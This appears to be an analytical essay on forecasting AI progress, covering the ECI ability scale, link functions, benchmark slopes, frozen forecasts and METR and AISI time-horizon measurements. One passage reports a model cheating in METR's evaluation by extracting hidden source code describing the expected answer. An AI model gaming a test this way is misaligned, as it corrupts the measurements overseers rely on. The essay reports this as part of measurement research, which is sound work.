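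Spacing matters in practice for *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimates how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. Zhu fitted an ability scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The scale uses the logit and gives each benchmark a slope. Ten benchmarks with results for both older and newer models anchor the scale.

Zhu then checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models released in different years. Six of the nine anchors that could be tested did not. Training on a benchmark's questions could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years. When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the ranking of the 496 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). However, the estimated extra price for a standard deviation of ability fell by about half, and the estimated yearly fall in price at constant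 capability went from about 59% to 32%.

Those figures treat the estimated abilities as exact. Zhu's prespecified method, which allows for errors in the abilities, gave a smaller change with an interval that included zero. Zhu's own audit was also the basis for choosing which anchors to drop, so the refit can't confirm that they were faulty. Still, anyone who had checked only the rankings would have concluded that removing the anchors made no difference.

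### Whether benchmarks share a curve

Lewis concedes that the exact link matters little, but this holds only if every benchmark has the same link, and he objects much more strongly to that assumption. On a logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% represents as much progress as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis sees no reason this should be true of chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks alike, and he reports that some of Epoch's plots look more S-shaped than others.

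In a reply to a reader, he compared benchmarks to rulers laid end to end. If the marks on each ruler are uneven in the same way, long distances will still come out about right. If the rulers themselves have different lengths, they won't. The second fault is more dangerous for a trend because newer and harder benchmarks measure the newer models, so a gradual change in the curves looks just like a change in the pace of progress. The ECI can separate the two only because it assumes that all the curves have the same shape. (The slopes of benchmarks have in fact risen since 2024, which is the subject of a later section.)

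His concession about the choice of link is fair for the claim he had in mind, that the chart would still show a broad and fairly steady rise, but it seems too generous for claims about acceleration. The 0.97 correlation between ECI values and their ranks leaves more room for distortion than the 0.996 correlation in the GPT-4 example, where the pace doubled.

Averaging over questions also gives a mathematical reason to expect different curves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the logistic curve that test theory uses for a single multiple-choice question and applies it to the expected score on a whole subtask. This is exact if the questions are all alike, but an average of logistic curves with different difficulties usually isn't logistic. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and half a difficulty of 6, all with a slope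 of 1. Raising a model's ability from 1 to 5 increases its expected score only from 37% to 63%, because at 1 it already solves most of the easy questions and at 5 it still fails most of the hard ones. The curve therefore flattens in the middle, which a single logistic curve can't reproduce.

Treating whole benchmarks as items also makes the scale depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They would prefer to use results for individual questions, but these aren't available for many benchmarks.

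Several studies from 2026 have results for individual questions. If all questions had the same slope, the simpler equation from the nine-score example would apply and the spacing would be much better justified. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested for equal slopes on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight, and within each benchmark the slopes varied about tenfold.

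The equal-slope model can still predict better than more flexible models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared them on results left out of the fit. The flexible models fitted the original data better but predicted the left-out results worse in three of four categories, probably because their extra parameters let them fit noise. When data are limited, a model can predict better than its alternatives even if its assumption is false, so better predictions are weak evidence for equal slopes or the intervals that would follow from them.

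A single number for ability may also be too simple. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models submitted to a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. Predictions based on one general ability ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, and adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Under every structure they tried, some items were still related in ways the abilities didn't explain. Many of the submissions were variants of a few base models, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

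Zhu found a starker exception when comparing the overall ability scale with separate scales fitted to the questions of five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. A transform could straighten the chess results, but it would not make chess a measure of the same ability as the other benchmarks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes one way to represent such exceptions, which is to place models and items on a map. A model's chance of success on an item then depends on the distance between them, as well as on the model's overall performance and the item's easiness.

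Lewis thinks Epoch AI might be able to build a true interval scale by selecting benchmarks with nearly identical slopes, though this would be difficult. But the scale would still measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. If Epoch instead dropped its assumptions and let every benchmark have its own curve, it could use all the data but would get only a ranking.

The reader who questioned Lewis suggested testing his criticism by refitting the ECI with other common link functions to see whether the apparent speed-up in 2024 remains. Another suggestion was to score each model only on benchmarks older than itself, or to let a benchmark's slope differ for models released before and after it. Lewis proposed using more flexible curves, or simulated data, to find how far the curves must bend to create a false acceleration. Epoch could also restrict the fit to benchmarks with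 similar slopes, or rate each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires and see whether the speed-up disappears after correcting for this.

He expects the speed-up to persist under a different link and to shrink only slightly when only older benchmarks determine the scores. He would treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a success, because a trend that persists whichever link is applied to all the benchmarks could still depend on the assumption that they share one.

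## Testing the line on models released later

A scale can reproduce every existing score and still be useless for forecasting, because frontier models may deviate from the line next year. To test the line, a forecaster has to predict the scores of models that don't exist yet and keep the procedure unchanged until those models are released.

### Freezing the forecast

Before the test models come out, the forecaster should publish:

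1. the items of each benchmark and the conditions under which models will attempt them
2. the transform, with the difficulty and slope of each benchmark
3. the rule for fitting the line, including its start date
4. the rule for deciding which new models count
5. predicted pass rates, with intervals, for particular dates
6. the same predictions from rival transforms and from a simple baseline

If developers might train on published items, the forecaster can deposit the items with a third party instead of publishing them. The line gives an ability for each future date, and the link function converts that ability into a pass rate on each benchmark, so the rival forecasts are all in the same units.

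On the earlier benchmark, the best models of five successive years passed 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88% of the items. The table extends the four fitted lines to a sixth year. The baseline repeats the last score.

| Forecast | Pass rate in year 6 | Expected failures on 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 95.3% | 9.5 |
| Probit | 96.3% | 7.4 |
| Complementary log-log | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Clipped linear | 100% | 0 |
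| No change | 88% | 24 |

Suppose the new model fails 10 of 200 items. Under the logit forecast, that result is 1.5 times as probable as under the probit forecast, 320 times as probable as under a forecast of no change, and about 2,400 times as probable as under the complementary log-log forecast. The clipped linear forecast gives any failure a probability of zero, so this result would refute it. The crude no-change baseline therefore predicts the result better than two of the four transforms do, though all four fitted the first five years fairly well.

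These ratios assume that models lie exactly on their trend. If models scatter around it with a standard deviation of half a logit, the logit forecast has a 95% interval from 88% to 98%, so a single model provides very little evidence.

A frozen scale also gets worse at telling models apart as they approach its ceiling, so it has to include benchmarks that today's models nearly always fail. The difficulty of those benchmarks is the hardest to estimate. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores there lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. If so, later models would beat the forecast on those benchmarks, and a forecaster could mistake the error for faster progress.

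### How the answer leaks in

Epoch AI refits the ECI to all its data together, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. If a new model scores far above its forecast on a hard benchmark, the refit can lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which moves the model part of the way back towards the line. The new scores also change the older models' values, and so change the line that was meant to predict the new model's value.

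Counting only frontier models can hide a failed forecast. If progress stops for a year, no model sets a record, so no new point appears below the line. Record scores also tend to be too high because of measurement error. If ten models all have a true value of 160 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them will measure about 163.1 on average. With forty such models, the best will measure about 164.3, although none is more capable. It is safer to compare the forecast with the frontier on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, whether or not a new model has arrived.

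The test also depends on which later models the evaluator has measured. METR warns that its list of time horizons isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and it names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a figure.

Choosing the start date after seeing the data may give the analyst the most freedom. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for the time horizon, each calculated from a different start date. The table uses each one to extrapolate from the 320-minute horizon that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

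| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 14.5 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours |

All three forecasts use the logarithm, but the longest predicted horizon is more than three times the shortest. The figure reported in November for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is closest to the last row. The task suite behind these forecasts couldn't have confirmed that figure, because METR considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A forecaster who picked the start date after seeing Astra's result could have claimed success for any result in this range.

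The same choice matters in cybersecurity. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### Two checks on the ability scales

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line slightly underestimated the capabilities of the models that followed. The researchers deliberately chose the hardest cutoff, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They left the later models out when fitting the line, but they apparently estimated the capabilities using all the scores, including those of later models.

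"Slightly" also depends on where the line begins. Capability rose by only 0.17 units a year between GPT-4 (1.60) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81), released 15 months later. At that pace the frontier would have reached 2.00 by the release of GPT-5, which scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues' line was steeper, presumably because their series also includes weaker models from before GPT-4.

From ECI data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5.2 Pro, released that month, scored 154.7. Extending the line from there gives about 165.6 for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI scored that model at 167, and the difference of 1.4 points is about five weeks of progress. At half the pace, roughly the rate before April 2024, the forecast would have been about 160, so the result is good evidence that progress didn't fall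 back to its earlier speed.

It is much weaker evidence that the pace stayed the same. If Astra's value is uncertain by about 3 points either way, as Claude Fable 5's was, the frontier could have risen by anywhere from 13 to 21 points a year since GPT-5.2 Pro. A new model's first value can also be based on as few as four benchmark scores, the minimum Epoch AI requires.

The scale was not fixed either. Epoch AI's September data put GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, which moves the forecast to 166.0 and reduces the error by more than a quarter. The date of the check matters even more. If Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, still held the record on 2 September, the frontier went from about 3 points below the line that day to 1.4 points above it on 3 September.

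### METR's seven-month forecast

METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this.

METR kept measuring new models on its original suite of 170 tasks for the rest of 2025, so both rates can be tested against later models on the same tasks. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 56 minutes, and covers the later models that set records on that suite. Four months is the middle of METR's faster range. All horizons are in minutes.

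| Model | Seven-month forecast | Four-month forecast | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66 | 75 | 94 | 48–165 |
| Grok 4 | 88 | 121 | 109 | 48–235 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 141 | 114 | 56–215 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 142 | 138 | 68–281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 137 | 258 | 173 | 81–411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 140 | 265 | 289 | 110–1,268 |

Every model beat the seven-month forecast, but the forecast falls within each model's interval. The root-mean-square error was 0.56 doublings for the seven-month rate and 0.31 for the four-month rate. Most of that difference comes from Claude Opus 4.5; without it, the errors are 0.39 and 0.33.

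The intervals make the test look weaker than it is. They allow for the chance that METR drew easier or harder tasks, but all the models attempted the same ones. One of the 2025 paper's main authors writes in a note published by METR that the error bars for comparing models are therefore somewhat smaller.

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with one of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Part of the faster trend therefore came from changing the tasks, which a frozen scale would have prevented. METR's correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models.

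The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days on both suites. A few new models hardly move a line fitted to six years of data, so the long-run figure can hide a recent change. The note still describes the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, as one of the paper's most important results. It also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper appeared, whereas a seven-month doubling time would give a factor of 2.4 over that period.

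A METR researcher's own forecasts had the same problem. The researcher published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and wrote about a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, that the software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

### The length of cyberattack tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure the government repeated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How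 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

AISI measures horizons at an 80% success rate and put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 4.9 doublings longer. If that model lay on the line, the frontier would reach eight hours around the start of 2029 at the slower rate and in late summer 2027 at the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more.

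Six tasks are too few to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours, because a model that solves only 80% of such tasks would still solve all of a random six about a quarter of the time. But near-perfect success on day-long tasks is hard to reconcile with either line, since the slower one implied an 80% horizon of roughly half an hour in the spring of 2026 and the faster one about 45 minutes.

AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models by leaving out each one in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range showed that the fit to past models was stable, but it did not indicate how the next two models would perform. AISI says that the exponential is "not a future prediction".

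AISI's procedure also shows how hard it is to keep a scale frozen. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that results stay comparable over time. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But with it, the results understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. A newer version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI first tested, so a forecaster has to decide in advance which version counts.

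AISI says it's unclear whether the two models' results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Performance also improved outside the original suite. The newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other.

### Backtests designed as tests

In other tests, researchers chose beforehand which results to hold back. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, came closest to a forecast fixed in advance. They combined standard benchmarks into three principal components, which are weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. They then predicted the logit of a model's score on a new task as a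 linear function of the components.

They fitted this rule to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They also publicly registered the formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models after four months. By 1 September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they report that the predictions held up on tasks other researchers had called emergent. Predictions from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, were much less accurate.

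This is strong evidence that the logistic curve carries over from weaker to stronger models. It doesn't test a straight line over time, because Ruan and colleagues needed each new model's scores on other benchmarks to make a prediction. Their method couldn't have predicted when such a model would appear.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives typical errors, in percentage points, for frontier models on six benchmarks. Elo is a rating based on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

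| Route to the forecast | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

A line on a shared ability scale predicted later scores better than a separate logit line for each benchmark when dates were the input. This supports the use of ability scales. But every method ended in a logistic curve, so the test can't show whether the logit is better than another transform. Some test windows lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

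They also forecast that in January 2026 the best public agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and a model in a simple agent program would solve 54%. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which is about six points below the first forecast. Near the top of the scale, faulty tasks could cause such a shortfall even if ability had stayed on its line. The gap between the two forecasts shows why test conditions must be held fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple program and 62% in the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits for the same model.

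They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that almost no result in the next few years could contradict it.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared curves for estimating the score that 98% of models fall below at a given amount of training compute. They fitted each curve to models from one period and checked whether 98% of the next period's models scored below it. The average error was 3.6 percentage points for a constant that ignored compute, 2.8 for a step function, 2.4 for a flexible rising curve and 2.2 for a logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling. The flexible curve had no advantage on later models, so the logistic shape was at least adequate.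 But they tested only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the test did not involve the extrapolation needed to forecast the frontier.

Technology forecasters have much longer records. In 2013 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six rival laws on 62 technologies, using only the data available at various past dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was nearly as accurate. The two laws give nearly the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it had tended to do. Even decades of data may therefore not show which of two curves forecasts better, though they can still show that progress is predictable to some extent.

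### Wrong transform or faster progress

When a forecast fails, the errors on individual benchmarks can help show why. Suppose a frozen scale has three benchmarks, each with a slope of 1, with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and the line predicts that a new model will have an ability of 3.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Progress sped up | 98% | 88% | 50% |
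| The transform is wrong near the ceiling | 89% | 73% | 27% |
| One skill improved | 95% | 88% | 27% |

In the second row, all three scores imply an ability of 4, so only the date was wrong. In the third row, the easy benchmark implies an ability of 2.1 and the others imply 3. If the transform caused this shortfall, older models that scored around 95% on other benchmarks should show a similar one, since the error depends on the pass rate and not on the release date.

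The last row resembles what Zhang and colleagues found. On four of their six benchmarks, the share of later models under the boundary stayed within 2 points of the target. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, later models exceeded the boundary too often. A faulty transform shared by all the benchmarks would probably not affect only mathematics, so better mathematical training is the more likely explanation.

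This comparison can't detect a relabelling that stretches the top of the scale and the benchmark curves together. The benchmarks would still give consistent capability estimates for each new model, and the trend would bend exactly as if progress had sped up.

Models that lag behind the frontier can help show whether a bend in the line comes from the scale. If the scale is stretched above 150, the line for a group that reaches 150 a year late should bend a year late. If something changed for all developers at once, both groups' lines should bend on the same date. A bend at the same score is harder to interpret, because the slower developers may have adopted the same new technique a year later.

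METR's scale could have such a stretch. According to the note published by METR, Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR had not timed people on most of the longer tasks. If its estimates of how long those tasks take people are too high, horizons will seem to grow faster when models begin to solve them. METR may therefore have misjudged the acceleration of 2025, but the long-run slope is safe, according to the note, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length.

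### How many models, and over what range

The number of models needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose ECI values scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what Epoch AI's intervals for the top models imply. Suppose also that the frozen line rises 15 points a year and was fitted to ten frontier models released over 15 months. The table shows how much data would then be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change of pace, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

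| New pace | New models | Period they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points a year | 4 | About 6 months |
| 20 points a year | 10 | Almost 2½ years |

Testing forty models in the first few months wouldn't remove the need to wait, because the frozen line's slope has an error of about 1.6 points a year, which affects the comparison with every new model. Fitting the line to a longer record helps as much as testing more new models.

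Ho and colleagues found that their method could detect a doubling of pace within two or three months in simulated data. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend it only for flagging changes that need further study.

The calculation in the table assumes that a fixed line exists and that models scatter around it independently. Progress may instead wander, with each year's surprise carried into the next. Farmer and François Lafond described the costs of 53 technologies in this way in 2016. In the simplest version, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m past yearly changes is proportional to

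τ + τ²/m

With two past changes, the typical error is 3.4 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead. Accurate predictions over nine months, such as the ECI's, therefore provide little support for a date in 2031.

Range matters most for choosing between transforms. Two years after the test in the first table, the logit line predicts a pass rate of 99.3% and the probit line predicts 99.85%. On 2,000 items, that is 13 failures versus 3, which would be easy to tell apart. However, if the answer key is wrong for 1% of the items, those items alone produce about 20 failures and hide the difference. Benchmarks of staggered difficulty avoid this problem because each new model can score between about 20% and 80% on several of them, and in that range a few bad items have little effect.

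## Checking the scale against units from outside the benchmark

The tests so far use only the models' scores, so a forecaster can stretch the ability scale and adjust the benchmarks' difficulties and curves to match. The forecaster can no longer adjust the difficulties if someone measures them separately, for example by timing people on each task.

Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring. In their method, the analyst estimates abilities and difficulties from the results, finds the curve that relates difficulty to the outside measurement, and then expresses each model's ability as the measurement at which it has a 50% chance of success. The Lexile Framework, an older example that many American schools use, expresses a child's reading level in terms of the difficulty of texts, which it calculates from sentence length and vocabulary.

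An outside unit, such as the time a task takes people, removes much of the freedom in choosing a scale, but not all of it. If a model passes half the tasks that take people an hour, that is true whether a chart shows minutes, logarithms of minutes or any other transform, so the one-hour figure doesn't come from the transform. But we can't tell from the timings whether going from one hour to two is as large a gain in capability as going from two to three, or from two to four.

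### METR's method step by step

METR's time horizon is the best-known anchored scale for AI. Some of its steps are measurements and others are choices:

| Step | What METR measures | What METR chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble tasks | | The kind of work, and only tasks that a program can score |
| Time people | The length of their attempts | Whom to time, how to average, and estimates where timings are missing |
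| Run the models | Passes and failures | The passing score, and how to treat cheating |
| Fit a curve to each model | | A logistic curve in the logarithm of human time |
| Read off the horizon | | A success rate of 50% |
| Draw the trend | Release dates | The logarithm of the horizon, and which models to include |

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks. They included 66 single steps of programming work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Most of the rest were software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, and its researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

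METR then fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance. A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7 per doubling passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. The equation closely resembles the ECI's, with log t in place of the difficulty D. The main difference is that METR gets t from a stopwatch, while Ho and colleagues infer D from the scores. (METR's slope also belongs to the model and not to the task.)

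METR uses release dates only at the end, when it fits a straight line to log h against time, so nothing earlier in the procedure could have made the horizons double at regular intervals.

METR uses 50% partly for practical reasons. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, it says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the suite. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

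### What the timings leave open

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When METR timed people on a small set of problems from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained that code. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

If contractors took ten times as long as maintainers on every task, switching to maintainers' times would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. But reaching a horizon of one month's work would then take 3.3 more doublings, or 13 more months at one doubling every four months. A forecast in human time therefore needs to specify whose time it uses.

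Errors that vary with task length also change the slope. METR repeated its analysis on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR suspects that the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. If they recorded 15-minute tasks as taking 5 minutes but estimated four-hour tasks correctly, a model that advanced from the first to the second would seem to have gained 5.6 doublings instead of 4.

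METR's treatment of failed human attempts may have the opposite effect. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. It acknowledges that a failure after five hours could instead count as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, which would increase the measured lengths. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks, compared with 236 of 249 on the tasks of a few seconds, so counting failures this way would probably lengthen the longer tasks most and make the horizons appear to grow faster.

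The method of averaging matters less. METR uses the geometric mean. For successful attempts of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, it gives 60 minutes, while the ordinary mean gives 70. Across the suite, using the ordinary mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

METR also has to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Human timings can't solve this problem, because it is in the models' results.

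Even accurate timings are useful only where they predict which tasks are hard for AI models. Ord describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, but notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that relies on vision. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress at one doubling every four months. METR also found that human time predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks, so a horizon for them would mean little even with perfect timings.

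AI performance on work outside benchmarks may differ in its trend as well as its level. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than their length predicted, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. Naam says that time horizons in real work are growing more slowly than on benchmarks, and thinks that tasks a program can score are a biased sample of that work. Forecasters can correct for messiness by lowering the line if it only shortens every horizon by a constant factor, but they also need a shallower slope if Naam is right.

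Human time, the outside unit, is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's suite have an expert's estimate because they lack a usable timing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

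Timing people on twenty month-long tasks, with four successful attempts at each, would take more than 13,000 working hours. If half of all attempts failed, and failed attempts took about as long as successful ones, the total would be about 27,000 hours, over ten times what METR collected for the original paper. These timings would show whether the estimated task lengths are right, and so whether errors in them have distorted the recent trend.

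### How closely the ECI and the time horizon agree

Ho and colleagues checked their ability scale against METR's horizons. They randomly chose about 60% of the models in METR's data, fitted a straight line from ability C to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the rest. R² was 0.85. With horizons in minutes, the line is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

so each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The table applies the formula to five models. Some of them probably helped to fit the line, so the table illustrates how close the agreement is and isn't a fresh test.

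| Model | Ability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 min | 109 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The largest miss, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 0.6 doublings, or between two and three months of progress at the recent pace.

The formula gives hours, and converting them to weeks depends on whether a week means 168 hours or 40 working hours. Ho and colleagues forecast an ability of 4.4 for October 2028, which the formula converts to about 1,900 hours. That is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Their forecast of 17 weeks therefore seems to use 168-hour weeks, which would make it about 71 working weeks. METR's threshold of one month, by contrast, means 167 working hours.

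Most single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well than the combined scale did. The logit of the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a test. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. In all, six benchmarks predicted the horizon better than the combined scale, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined scale had.

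The 0.85 is an R², though a commenter on Lewis's post quoted it as a correlation, r. The correlation is at least the square root of 0.85, about 0.92, so the comment understated the agreement.

Even so, a correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two measures that rise over time will correlate. For example, 25 models might be released evenly over two and a half years while both scales rise steadily, with each model deviating randomly from each trend, typically by two and a half months of progress. Even if the deviations on the two scales were unrelated, R² would be about 0.85. A stricter test is to subtract the trend from each scale and check whether models ahead of the trend on one are also ahead on the other. In this example, that correlation would be close to zero.

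The two scales also share their models and much of their subject matter. If developers concentrate on programming and mathematics, models will improve on both scales without necessarily improving at other work. Shared subject matter doesn't guarantee agreement, since SWE-bench Verified covers the same kind of work as METR's tasks but had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. Still, the agreement between the two scales would be stronger evidence if the outside tasks were ones developers don't train for.

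Finally, correlation is far too weak a test to establish that a scale has equal steps. In the earlier GPT-4 example, a relabelling that doubled the apparent pace of progress correlated at 0.996 with the original scale. The match between the ECI and the log horizon is good evidence that both rank models in broadly the same order and that neither is wildly stretched relative to the other, but it isn't enough to determine whether the pace of progress doubled.

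### Hours or doublings

The timings fit equally well whether capability is proportional to the time horizon or to the horizon's logarithm. Capability is growing exponentially in the first case and roughly linearly in the second.

Lewis argues against the unlogged horizon because, on that scale, the routine upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is a bigger advance than everything before it, which he finds implausible. On the same scale, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He concedes that the Opus comparison may be unfair because the estimates are very uncertain at horizons that long, but he finds similar results for earlier models.

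His explanation is that human time itself grows exponentially with difficulty:

t = 10^(difficulty − skill)

Taking logarithms gives log t = difficulty − skill. Equal steps in log t are then equal steps in difficulty, and a less skilled person takes longer by the same multiple on every task. Psychologists have found that people's completion times roughly fit this pattern. On this view, the difficulty of the tasks models can do rises steadily, and horizons grow exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty.

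A METR researcher gave a similar reason in an earlier exchange with Lewis. A task often consists of several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If every task consists of three tasks from the level below, task length triples with each level of complexity.

This argument affects the word "exponential" more than the straight line, because it doesn't explain why horizons doubled at fairly regular intervals.

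Lewis also considers the reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can take over tasks twice as long may be worth twice as much. Whether it is depends on how a company's working hours are divided among tasks of different lengths, which a forecaster would need to know. Suppose the tasks range from one hour to 1,024 hours, and each doubling of length accounts for a tenth of all the hours worked. Each doubling of the horizon then brings another tenth of the work within reach, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the horizon. If each doubling of length instead accounts for twice as many hours as the one before, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

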